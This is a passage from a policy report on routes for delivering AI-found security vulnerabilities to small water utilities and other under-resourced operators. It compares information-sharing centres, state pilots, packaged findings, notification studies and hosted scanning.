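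The mix of participants also makes the results harder to interpret. A county with ten security staff will probably do well with these models, and an average across all participants could hide how a town with one technician did. The most useful figures would be the number of repairs small participants completed and the hours they spent on them. So far the center has promised implementation guidance, lessons learned and recommendations, but not these figures.

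### MS-ISAC after the loss of federal money

MS-ISAC shows what can happen to an intermediary that depends on one funder. Before the federal government began cutting its funding in March 2025, MS-ISAC gave free monitoring and other security services to 19,000 state, local, tribal and territorial organizations and communities, according to Senator Mark Warner in MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. For some months after the cuts began, the center kept services going with its own funds, spending more than $1 million a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. It also ended its support for a sister center that served election offices.

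CISA's cooperative agreement with the center ended on 30 September 2025. CISA said the agreement ended as planned and that it would instead support state and local governments through grants, free tools and its own experts. The center told StateScoop that the cuts would leave those governments vulnerable to persistent attacks by foreign adversaries. Both had a stake, since CISA was defending its budget decision and the center had lost its main federal partner.

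MS-ISAC now charges for membership, with prices based on an organisation's operating budget. Members that stop paying lose the services after a short grace period, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. The Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* says that its government members are now its only source of support and guide its work, so a single decision in Washington can no longer end the program. But fees deter the operators with the least money, the ones a developer would be trying to reach.

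It isn't clear how many members left MS-ISAC. OpenAI wrote in September that MS-ISAC serves "thousands" of public-sector organisations, which could mean 3,000 or 19,000. Some must have left, because Warner's bill would require CISA to try to win them back. The bill would provide $50 million a year, or about $2,600 for each of the 19,000 former recipients.

In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency let recipients of federal cyber grants spend the money on individual services from the center, but not on a membership that bundled services (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). The center now advertises that the grants can pay for membership too.

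OpenAI's subsidy doesn't replace the federal money MS-ISAC lost, which paid for monitoring and the people who did it. Model access adds to those people's work. A developer that wants MS-ISAC to serve small members would probably have to fund analysts as well.

MS-ISAC's membership is also limited to governments and public bodies, which more funding would not change. This leaves out privately owned water systems and, because their customers own them, most electric cooperatives. The pilot includes "critical infrastructure organizations," which may let in some of these operators, but the center has not said on what terms.

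### The centres for water, electricity and health

Three other centres serve operators that MS-ISAC does not cover. WaterISAC was founded by water associations and serves drinking-water and wastewater utilities. E-ISAC serves the electricity industry and belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid. Health-ISAC's members include hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers.

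A fair comparison of the centres would count their members that have no security staff, but no such count seems to be public. Sector size still gives some indication of how much of its sector each centre could reach. The United States has around 3,000 electric utilities, somewhat under 2,000 rural hospitals and some 45,000 small community water systems. If each centre had 1,000 small members, E-ISAC would cover about a third of all electric utilities, Health-ISAC about half of the rural hospitals, and WaterISAC about 2% of the small water systems.

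Electricity and health are better suited to a single national centre. Water needs more local organisations, such as the state rural water associations, whose field staff visit small systems in person. These associations have the trust that most national bodies lack, but few have anyone who could judge a security model's output. A developer could pair a state association with a body that employs analysts, such as MS-ISAC or a shared monitoring service like the Water Watch Center.

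Before choosing a centre, a developer should ask how many of its members are under a given size and how many of those used any of its services in the past year. The second number matters more, because a utility can pay its dues without ever reading the centre's emails.

### Texas's test of the state route

On 31 August 2026 the White House and the state of Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a pilot that gives Texas water and wastewater utilities free security help from private companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, leads the project, and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work on the ground. Planning began before the July attacks on water systems, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026).

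Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) names 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Dragos. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. The companies will use AI tools as well as ordinary security products, but none of the accounts identifies the models.

Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* promises participating utilities assessments, hands-on help with repairs, and newer defensive measures. The help with repairs is the most valuable part for a small utility, because access to a model does not get the repairs done. The command also plans to map weaknesses across the sector, which could show that the same modem or controller is causing trouble in 200 towns.

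The pilot's reach is unknown. MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas* noted that the official announcement gave neither a number of participants nor a completion date. Press accounts say the pilot will last six months, which takes it to the end of February 2027. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants. If each of the 13 companies took on 20 utilities, the pilot would reach 260 of these, or about 2.5%. That would be enough to learn from if Texas reports what the companies fixed.

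Texas can try this because it has already funded the staff. The legislature created Texas Cyber Command in 2025 with $135 million in state money to defend state and local systems and coordinate the response to attacks. Governor Greg Abbott's office calls it the largest state cybersecurity department in the country, and WaterTechOnline's *Texas launches cyber defense for Texas water supply* repeats that description.

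The state also runs regional security centres at universities. At the conference that MeriTalk covered, Philip Stupak described them as a way to give students practical experience while supporting organisations that have no security expertise. Such a centre could be a good place for a developer's access because it could hold the account, have students judge findings under supervision, and send someone to a nearby utility. This would also be much cheaper than hiring analysts at market rates. However, students leave every year, so a centre would have to keep training and vetting new ones, and the more permissive access tiers require background checks. There seem to be no published figures on how many small utilities the centres serve, so their value for this purpose is uncertain.

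South Carolina has begun a similar project through an existing critical infrastructure program, which its governor set up by executive order in 2017. The six-month Project Lifeline 250, launched on 26 October, offers rural hospitals free help from companies including Cisco and Microsoft. According to MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina*, the companies will strengthen hospital networks, supply backup technology to keep care going after an attack, and identify high-risk devices in critical care. If the project succeeds, other states won't need a $135 million agency before they start their own.

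### What a state can do that an association cannot

An association can advise a member to disconnect an exposed controller. A state can require it, pay for it and send someone to help.

States can also buy services for all their local bodies at once. California has a statewide MS-ISAC membership that local bodies can join free, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a partial refund or a credit to organisations that had already bought their own. Each organisation still has to log in to a portal and enrol, however. A state that contracted for a model-based service would do better to enrol every utility automatically and let any that object opt out, though the service would still need each utility's permission before it examined anything inside the network.

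Buying access has become somewhat easier. In September OpenAI and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement that also covers state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says these governments pay nothing for licences that normally cost $15 per user per month, and half price for usage. A state therefore doesn't have to negotiate its own price, but it still has to hire people to use the model on behalf of utilities, and public hiring can take longer than a six-month pilot.

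Slow purchasing is a weakness of the state route. A state may need a budget request, a tender and a contract before it can spend anything, and OpenAI wants defenders to use up its $1 billion by about March 2027. States with an existing contract or agency can meet that date. The others would start in September, and the process often takes a year.

Capacity is uneven as well. StateScoop cited a survey in which 46% of state governments met a benchmark for mature security practices, compared with 35% of local governments. A developer that gave every state the same access would be relying on some agencies that have not secured their own networks, let alone those of their utilities.

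The hardest problem may be that utilities fear the regulator. A manager who lets a state agency look for weaknesses may worry that the agency will cite the utility for what it finds. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. The dispute was partly about the agency's legal powers, but it also showed that water associations will fight security help when it is part of an inspection.

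Texas has a partial answer for utilities that its Public Utility Commission oversees. SCIS's *Texas Cybersecurity Outreach Program* describes an independent monitor that works between the utilities and the commission. Participation is voluntary, and the monitor holds quarterly security meetings and runs exercises in which utilities practise responding to an attack. A developer could ask for a similar separation, in which the body that runs the model cannot fine anyone and a written rule sets out what it may tell the regulator. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger to the water supply, and utilities would want to read the rule before they signed.

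### Ukraine and other national governments

A national government can do the same job for a whole country. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI and Ukraine announced an agreement that gives Ukrainian cybersecurity officials access to Daybreak to protect power, water and other services. Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, said at the announcement that the intended uses include responding to incidents, sorting threats, analysing logins, taking inventory of systems, reviewing code and checking vulnerabilities.

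CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidised tokens to support the initiative, but that money may not all be for Ukraine. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a $1 billion global commitment that would start in the United States and then extend to partner countries. OpenAI's later account of its work with NATO discusses Ukraine's use of Daybreak but gives no sum.

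The larger reading is also hard to reconcile with how much organisations actually use. NATO, one of the heaviest users OpenAI has described, consumes up to 300 billion tokens a month. Even at $125 per million tokens, the highest price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, that would cost $37.5 million a month, or $225 million over six months. Ukraine would have to use more than four times as much as NATO to spend $1 billion in the same period. The $1 billion is probably the global commitment, and Ukraine will get an unstated share of it.

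Ukraine meets several of the conditions for an intermediary unusually well. According to Kushneruk, it faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year. Its defenders have had practice since Russian hackers shut down part of the power grid in 2015, and its government has a wartime reason to act quickly. Kushneruk said the tools would help capable defenders work faster and would not replace them. That is encouraging for governments with experienced staff but doesn't help much in places without them. It is unclear from public accounts whether small local utilities in Ukraine will get any of the help.

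European agencies have produced better evidence, mostly by working on software that many organisations share. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and fixes exist for all four. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for EU institutions, published the results of using several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed that 95% were genuine.

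That rate is far better than a two-person utility could expect from its own list of findings. But maintainers know their code, and the agencies may have screened the issues before sending them. The result supports having experts at a public agency check findings before anyone else has to deal with them. It is only weak evidence on whether an agency can get a repair done at a small town's water utility.

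### Operators who never join

Access through associations could mostly help operators who were already coping, because utilities choose whether to join, and one that pays dues and sends someone to the annual conference is probably better protected than one that does neither. Existing programs give some reason to worry about this, since MS-ISAC members must now pay unless their state does, and Texas asks interested utilities to send an email.

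Associations are better than strangers at finding volunteers, as the Cyber Readiness Institute's phone calls showed, but both methods reach only utilities that volunteer. States already deal with utilities that join nothing. They license the people who run treatment plants, inspect community water systems every few years, and lend money for pipes and pumps. The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends adding cybersecurity to operators' licensing and continuing education, which would reach the plant operator in a two-person utility whether or not the utility belongs to an association.

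A state could use the same contacts to offer help. An inspection notice could include a one-page form that lets a regional university centre or the state's rural water association examine the utility's equipment. The utility would sign once, and the helper would report to the utility, not the inspector. Some managers would still refuse because the form came from the regulator. Others would sign but have no time for the repairs, which is why the institute also recommends hands-on technical help and warns that a free offer is not enough. For utilities that never reply, the remaining option is to check what is visible from outside their networks, which doesn't require a signed form.

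This reply depends on states being willing to share their contacts with a helper they don't control. Developers have some influence because they decide which intermediaries keep their access. Before renewing access, they could ask each intermediary how many of the operators it helped had never used its services before.

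## Would packaged findings work better than tools?

A utility that belongs to no association and has no account with a developer can still receive a packaged finding, a checked report of one weakness in its own equipment. The sender does the judging, which took up 60 of the 134 hours in the two-person utility's budget, more than any other item.

### The parts of a packaged finding

A package has to include proof that the flaw is real, a list of the recipient's affected devices, how urgent the flaw is, the exact fix or workaround, who can carry it out, and a person to call.

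Suppose a model examines a cellular modem's software and finds that the settings page doesn't check the login on one kind of request. Anyone who can reach the page could change the modem's settings and get through to the controller behind it. The modem and the flaw are invented, but the two reports below show how a model's output usually differs from something a town employee can use.

| Part | Raw model report | Packaged finding |
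|---|---|---|
| Proof | Probable missing login check in the function that saves settings | An engineer reproduced the flaw on the same model of modem on 3 March |
| Device | Firmware 4.2, possibly earlier versions | The modem at the Well 3 pump house |
| Urgency | Critical | Fix this week, because the page is open to the internet |
| Fix | Add a check to the source code | Install version 4.3; until then, switch off remote management in the settings menu |
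| Who can do it | Blank | The integrator, or anyone with the modem's administrator password |
| Contact | Blank | An engineer at the state rural water association, on the number the utility already has |

The raw report may be correct, but the town employee can't use it because the town doesn't have the source code. The modem's maker could start work on it the same afternoon.

Scanning code can't supply three of the six parts. Urgency depends on where the modem sits, since the same flaw behind a good firewall could wait for the integrator's next visit. The sender also has to know something about the recipient to identify the device and the person who can fix it. A developer rarely does, so it would need help from the modem's maker, a state agency or an association.

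### Checking before delivery

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on how often a frontier model's findings prove correct. By late May 2026, it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reports that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

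The checkers reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic says it did this partly because maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports.

These are good results for a machine, but a recipient who couldn't sort the findings would still have trouble using them. Of 100 raw findings marked high or critical, about nine would be false, 28 would be real but less serious than labeled, and 62 would be as serious as labeled.

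At the 90 minutes per finding assumed for the two-person utility, sorting the findings would take 150 hours, or about 37 weeks at four hours a week. If the staff accepted every finding without sorting, they would spend about 27 hours arranging repairs for nine flaws that don't exist, and the integrator would bill them for the visits. If they dismissed every finding, they would leave 62 serious flaws open, and a small office would probably start doing this after two or three unnecessary visits.

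Raw findings are likely less useful to a small operator than the 90.6% "true positive" rate suggests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, some of which are in code that users can hardly ever reach. The rate also doesn't account for whether the recipient owns the affected product.

The figures cover flaws in source code, which a checker can often confirm by making the program crash. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for a model reading a firewall's settings or a controller's project file. That rate could be higher, since a default password is easy to recognise, or lower, since a setting that looks dangerous may be harmless because of how the plant is wired.

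### Reports are arriving faster than patches

Anthropic keeps a public count of its findings in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
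| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Over those five months, reports grew by about 3,500 and patches by about 530. The gap is slightly misleading, because some reports were only weeks old in November and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic had also just removed many duplicates from its totals. Still, maintainers told the company in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

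The outside firms that check the findings are overloaded too. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, or 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the process. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. Water operators can't handle unchecked reports the way experienced maintainers can.

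A developer that wants to send packages to small operators will therefore run short of checkers long before it runs short of findings. The checkers would do well to start with products that thousands of small operators share, because one checked finding can go into every package about that product.

### Sending the finding to the maker

The cheapest way to protect small customers may be to send the finding to the company that makes their controllers or billing software, as CERT Polska did with MikroTik's routers. That company can write one patch and offer it to every customer.

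Anthropic already works partly in this way. It said in June that many of its 150 new Glasswing partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing, fixing and deploying patches. The shift matters for small operators because software makers are much better placed than volunteers to fix software. Anthropic reported that business customers using its code-scanning product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far faster than the open-source projects, and attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code.

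Some fixes take more steps to reach operators. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The wolfSSL maintainers have patched it, but a company that built the library into its modem must still add the new version to its firmware (the software inside the device), test it and publish an update. The utility or its integrator must then install that update. Anthropic also lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, free software for exchanging data between industrial machines, and the fix must reach a pump station the same way. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and notes that this doesn't guarantee wide installation.

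How much a packaged finding protects operators depends mainly on who installs the update. If a billing company runs its software on its own servers, it can update every town overnight. Someone has to update a controller in a well house by hand, which often requires a visit and sometimes a planned shutdown.

If 5,000 small utilities use a controller and only one in ten installs a patch for it, 500 utilities will have fixed the flaw. At the earlier estimate of 25 utilities a year, an association's analyst who judges findings one utility at a time would need 20 years to serve 500. This comparison overstates the patch's value, since the patch removes one flaw while the analyst reviews everything the utility has. But it suggests that even a patch few utilities install can be worth the effort.

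The other 4,500 utilities may be worse off for a while. Software makers usually keep a flaw's details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and Anthropic follows the same convention. Once the patch is out, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make this kind of work quicker and cheaper. A utility that needs a quote, a council vote and its integrator's next free week can easily miss a 45-day window.

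Makers can reduce that risk by contacting customers before the details come out, since they or their distributors often know who bought the equipment. A developer that gives a maker early access could ask it in return to do this and to report later how many small customers installed the fix. None of this helps with equipment the maker no longer supports.

### What happens when someone tells the owners

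Security researchers separate disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw, from notification, which means telling the people who run the vulnerable systems. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of how to reach both groups, treats notification at scale as harder because it tends to involve more parties and the finder must work out whom to contact. Researchers have tested notification at scale in controlled experiments for a decade, and the results give reason to worry about any plan to email findings to 45,000 water systems.

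The closest match to a small utility's situation is *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016). The weaknesses the researchers reported included about 46,000 industrial control devices that anyone on the internet could reach. They looked up the contact registered for each network and randomly assigned the contacts to groups. They emailed some contacts directly. For others, they wrote to a national computer emergency team or asked the American one, US-CERT, to pass the information on. They did not notify a control group.

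Direct emails with full details worked best. Within two days, 6.8% of the contacts who received them had fixed at least one control device, compared with 1.7% of those whose national team had been told and 1.0% of those assigned to US-CERT. After two weeks, the rate for direct emails was three times the control group's. Even with the most successful emails, no more than 18% of contacts acted, and many of those fixed only some of their devices. Sending a second round of emails a month later made no difference.

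The group assigned to be notified through US-CERT did no better than the group that received no notification. The researchers suspected that the agency never passed the reports on. The result is a reason for caution about the intermediaries discussed earlier, because one that doesn't forward the findings it receives is worse than having none.

The registered contact for a network may also be an internet provider. For a water utility's pump-house modem, it could be the cellular carrier, which may not know what the modem controls.

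In the same year, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a similar test on 44,790 vulnerable websites (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). Nearly all had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, that an update already fixed. The other 925 had flaws specific to the site, which their owners probably didn't know about. The researchers tried four ways of reaching the owners for a month in early 2016, with reminders every two weeks.

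| Who received the report | WordPress flaws gone | Site-specific flaws gone |
|---|---|---|
| General mailboxes at the site's own address | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered owner | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The company hosting the site | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Emergency teams and other trusted bodies | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

A notification campaign can easily look more effective than it is. In the WordPress column, about a quarter of the notified sites became safe, but so did 23.3% of the sites that were not notified, mostly through routine updates. The reports had a clearer effect on the site-specific flaws, which had no update to install.

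Most site owners never saw the reports sent to them. Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports and recorded views of 2,064 (5.8%). Messages bounced, landed in spam folders or went to mailboxes nobody read. The five hosting companies with the most affected sites opened none of the reports about them. About 40% of the sites where someone read the report then fixed the problem.

One closed community of security professionals accounted for about half of the site-specific reports opened through the trusted bodies. Ten of the 20 national emergency teams acknowledged the email but opened no reports. The supplier route was also discovered by accident. Nine of the sites used the same faulty component from an outside company, and all nine became safe on 8 February, when that company fixed it.

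Two years later the group tried to do better. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent six styles of email to the owners of more than 24,000 websites. One carried a digital signature, and another opened with a friendly note and no technical details. The researchers then tried letters, phone calls, contact forms and social media, but found no channel more promising than email. Owners reported distrusting the messages or putting off repairs they knew about. However, the phone calls and letters went only to owners who hadn't reacted to earlier emails, so they were tested on the hardest cases.

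Later work has looked more closely at why owners ignore these messages. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found the same privacy-related mistake on 12.7% of the 1.3 million websites they scanned. They report that earlier campaigns had trouble reaching owners, and that owners mistrusted the messages or thought the issue unimportant. Their title names trust, framing and support as what matters.

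### Quarantine

Internet providers can get a customer's attention more forcefully by putting the connection into a "walled garden", a restricted network that shows a warning and little else until the customer deals with the problem. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* reports a study of 220 home customers whose devices, such as cameras and recorders, were infected with Mirai, a program that takes over poorly secured devices. The walled garden cleaned up 92% of the infections within 14 days. An email alone had no observable effect compared with no notice.

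Quarantine doesn't always work this well. In another trial, quarantined customers who received the provider's old generic instructions did no better than customers who heard nothing, and clearer instructions seem to have made the difference. Still, a walled garden addresses both obstacles described in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which are reaching the right party and giving that party a reason to act.

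Nobody should cut off a water system's link to its pumps to get the utility's attention. A cellular carrier might instead be able to block incoming connections from the public internet to the utility's modem while leaving its private link up. Someone would first have to check that the integrator and the alarms don't depend on the blocked connections.

The experiments suggest that developers would do better with a familiar sender, a complete message that doesn't require a click, and an organisation that has agreed in advance to forward findings. They are weaker evidence on how many utilities would respond, because most recipients ran websites or networks and got automated messages from a university they had no dealings with. Plant operators might well respond more often to a call from the circuit rider (the association's travelling technician) about a pump that could stop. After the July attacks,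 they would also find the warning easier to believe.

### Water control screens: Censys and the EPA

The strongest case for packaged findings involves the kind of operator this report covers. In October 2024, researchers at Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, noticed an unusual security certificate on a group of web servers. The servers ran human-machine interfaces (HMIs), the screens operators use to watch and control a plant, for water facilities across the United States.

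In *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, Censys sorted nearly 400 systems by how much access they gave visitors. Of these, 95 required a login, 264 let anyone view the plant's readings, and 40 let anyone with a web browser change the settings.

EPA and CISA (2024) had already described how pro-Russian hackers got into water systems' control screens that year, pushed pumps and blowers past their normal limits, turned off alarms and changed passwords to lock out the operators.

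Censys contacted the software's manufacturer and the Environmental Protection Agency rather than the utilities, because earlier attempts had led it to expect that utilities would ignore or resent a message from a stranger. The manufacturer was polite but promised nothing. The agency, which had already worked with Censys that summer, assigned its regional offices to the most exposed systems and also contacted the manufacturer. After that, the manufacturer worked urgently with its customers and helped some of them set up multi-factor authentication.

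| Date | Progress on the 304 systems open to visitors |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | Censys sends its list to the EPA |
| Nine days later | 24% secured, according to the EPA |
| Mid-November 2024 | 58% secured |
| May 2025 | Fewer than 20 still open |

More than nine in ten systems were secured or offline within about seven months. That is much better than the result of any of the email experiments, though the comparison isn't exact. Censys had no control group, and some utilities would have closed their screens anyway. Li and colleagues counted contacts rather than devices and followed them for weeks.

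The list Censys sent already had most of what a packaged finding needs. A screenshot proved that each system was real and open, the page title usually gave the owner and place, and the three-way sorting showed which systems were urgent. The EPA was a sender that utilities would recognise, and the manufacturer supplied people who knew how to secure the product. IT Brew's *A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities* (2025) quotes a Censys researcher calling the team "essentially a data supplier". That seems a realistic role for an AI developer too.

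One reason to be cautious is that almost every condition was favorable. All the systems ran the same software, so one manufacturer could help every customer, and the problem could be fixed by changing a setting instead of installing new equipment. A regulator also had the time and authority to call people. Working through a list of 300 utilities with 40 makes of controller would be much slower.

Censys also did not need a frontier model. It found the systems with an ordinary outside scan and sorted them by checking a status page for a few lines of text. A developer's models would help more when the flaw is hidden in code, or when a thousand technical reports have to be rewritten as clear letters.

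### What the recipient still has to do

Packaged findings go out of date. All but two of the systems Censys found were reachable only by a numerical internet address, which can change after a power cut or a lost connection. When an address stopped responding, Censys couldn't tell whether the utility had fixed the problem or the screen had moved to a new address. It had to search for the certificate again and match the page titles. A package should include the date of the last check, and the sender should check again just before delivery and after the repair.

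A recipient also learns little from being told which setting to change. More than 12% of hijacked websites that owners cleaned up after warnings through Google were attacked again within 30 days, and many owners had never dealt with the original cause. An employee can learn a little if the package includes a step to check the utility's other sites for the same modem. But the package won't give the utility a backup or practice in running the plant by hand.

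Packages cover only what the sender knows about. They will miss a device that isn't connected to the internet or on any maker's customer list, and a password that three people share. Utilities may also hesitate to accept packages because a written warning is a record that they knew about the flaw.

Someone then has to carry out the repair. Under the earlier assumptions, a utility that received six finished packages would need about 30 hours to arrange and confirm the work, compared with 134 hours if it ran the model itself. At four hours a week, those 30 hours would take roughly two months. The sender could reduce this time further by attaching a work order that the employee only has to forward to the integrator.

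## Could developers or public bodies scan recipients' exposed systems for them?

Censys found the open water control screens from its own computers, without a password or a plant visit. A hosted scan offers that kind of search as a regular service.

### How a hosted scan works

Suppose the two-person utility has a website, an office broadband connection and the unrecorded cellular modem at its well house.

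The scanning body first has to work out which internet addresses belong to the utility. The website is easy to find, and one phone call is enough to identify the office connection. The modem is much harder to identify because it is on a phone company's network. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys counted about 134,000 devices running industrial control services on the open internet in early 2026. Roughly 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration records name the carrier instead of the operator. Verizon's cellular network alone held 27.5% of the exposed operator screens.

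A scan limited to addresses the utility provides will miss any systems the utility has forgotten. Whoever runs the scan should also search all exposed devices for the town's name in page titles or security certificates.

Next the scanner gets permission, usually through a signed form. It then tries to connect to each address on a set of ports, the numbered channels that separate different kinds of traffic. A secure website normally uses port 443, and many industrial controllers use port 502. The scanner records what comes back, such as a login page or the software's name and version.

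A scanner compares the responses it gets from exposed systems with lists of known vulnerabilities. This produces some false alarms, because a manufacturer may fix an old version without changing the version number. It also misses many weaknesses in water systems. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* describes a study by the security firm Securin that found only two relevant federal advisories for the controller maker Unitronics. But attackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers between November 2023 and January 2024 through default or missing passwords. A scanner that flags any controller reachable from the public internet, whatever its version, would have caught those.

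Someone then checks the results and sends the utility a report in the packaged form described earlier. A later scan checks whether the problem is gone. CISA's *Vulnerability Scanning* (2023), a fact sheet on the federal agency's scanning service, gives an interval of seven days between scans for systems with no known weaknesses and six days for those with minor ones.

This would take little of the utility's time. If the form takes two hours and the scan finds two exposed devices, arranging and confirming the repairs would bring the total to about 12 hours, or three weeks at four hours a week. That is far less than the 134 hours of running a model, partly because the scan examines less.

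### What a frontier model could add

Ordinary scanning software can already do most of this. Frontier models might help with the parts that need judgment.

Frontier models could work out who owns a device. A scanner can't link a control screen titled "Elm St Booster 2" to a place, but a model could compare the name with public maps, council minutes and construction tenders, and suggest a town. Models could also recognise an unfamiliar login page as the front of a pump controller, explain a fix in terms of the menu the employee will see, and identify when two or three small faults together give an intruder a way in.

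Wiz, a security company that Google owns, has tried the last of these on public services. *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) describes a free program that Wiz launched on 24 September with Google DeepMind and with guidance from CISA. An AI agent examines public websites and applications, and Wiz's researchers test each finding only as far as needed to prove that it matters. The company says organisations have fixed hundreds of exposures as a result.

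Two of its examples are hospitals. At one, anyone online could take control of the staff's mobile alert channel. At the other, a faulty upload form on an appointment page would have let an attacker take control of a server holding patients' clinical information. The agent also found a municipal data service that exposed the personal records of about 5,000 elderly residents, and a leaked database that would have let an intruder change a rail operator's routes and schedules.

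These are serious findings at the kind of organisation that rarely pays for such tests, and they suggest that an AI-run scan can do more than match version numbers. But Wiz reported them itself, and we can't tell from a list of successes how many organisations the agent scanned for each one, or how often it was wrong. None of Wiz's five public-interest examples is a water utility. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* (Geller, 2026) reports that the program is open to all infrastructure operators and covers utilities' operational technology, so evidence on water may follow.

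Identifying the owners of exposed industrial devices is the addition small utilities need most, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well models do it. The water control screens would make a good test, because the Environmental Protection Agency and the manufacturer traced most of their owners. A developer could give a model the original screenshots and count how many owners it names correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time would misattribute 15 of 300 screens, and each of those warnings would reveal one utility's weakness to another, so a person should confirm the owner before any warning goes out.

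### CISA's free scanning service

In the United States, CISA already offers free hosted scans to public and private organisations, which can start enrolling by email. According to *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (Snow, 2026), utilities get continuous checks of their internet-facing systems for known vulnerabilities and weak settings, and a weekly report with recommended fixes. Snow's organisation, WaterISAC, encourages its members to enrol. Federal advice to water systems (EPA, 2024) put reducing exposure to the public internet first and recommended the scans as a way to do it.

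Few water systems had enrolled in the service at the last detailed count. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* reported 165 enrolled water and wastewater utilities in July 2023, out of about 168,000 systems, or about one in a thousand. Even a tenfold increase since then would bring enrollment to about 1%.

CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that were enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024. CyberScoop reported a 201% increase in enrolment overall, and Enterprise Security Tech's *Critical Infrastructure Fights Back* reported 242% for water. But *Critical Infrastructure Fights Back* also gives a starting figure of 3,874, which makes the overall increase 101%. The 201% figure seems to be the final number as a percentage of the first. If the water figure has the same error, enrolment there grew to about 2.4 times its starting level, not 3.4 times.

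CISA tells prospective participants that newcomers typically reduce their exposure by 40% in their first year, and that most see improvement within 90 days. A drop that large would be valuable, and it is plausible because a weekly list shows exposed devices to offices that have no inventory. But the figure doesn't show how much of the drop the scanning caused.

Organisations choose to enrol, so a manager who has just decided to take security seriously may sign up for the scans, hire a better contractor and replace an old firewall in the same month, and CISA's figures would include the improvement from all three. Some exposed devices would have disappeared anyway as equipment wore out, just as many websites in Stock and colleagues' experiment became safe without a warning.

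Averages can also mislead when the group is growing. Suppose 100 large organisations have ten exposed services each, and 100 small ones with two each then enrol. The average falls from ten to six without anybody fixing anything. An earlier CISA analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided this problem by following nearly 3,500 organisations that had all enrolled before April 2022. It found that they had improved how they dealt with known vulnerabilities and with exploitable services on the internet. That is better evidence, though the analysis did not compare them with organisations outside the program.

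CISA could build a comparison group at little cost, because exposure is visible from outside whether or not an organisation has enrolled. According to the fact sheet, places are limited and the agency manages a queue, so it could count the exposed devices of utilities still waiting and compare them with those of utilities that joined at about the same time. Censys's worldwide count is a rough substitute. It shows exposed industrial devices rising about 4% in two and a half years, so no general decline explains the 40% fall among participants. That is mildly encouraging, although CISA's figure covers every kind of exposure and Censys's covers only industrial devices.

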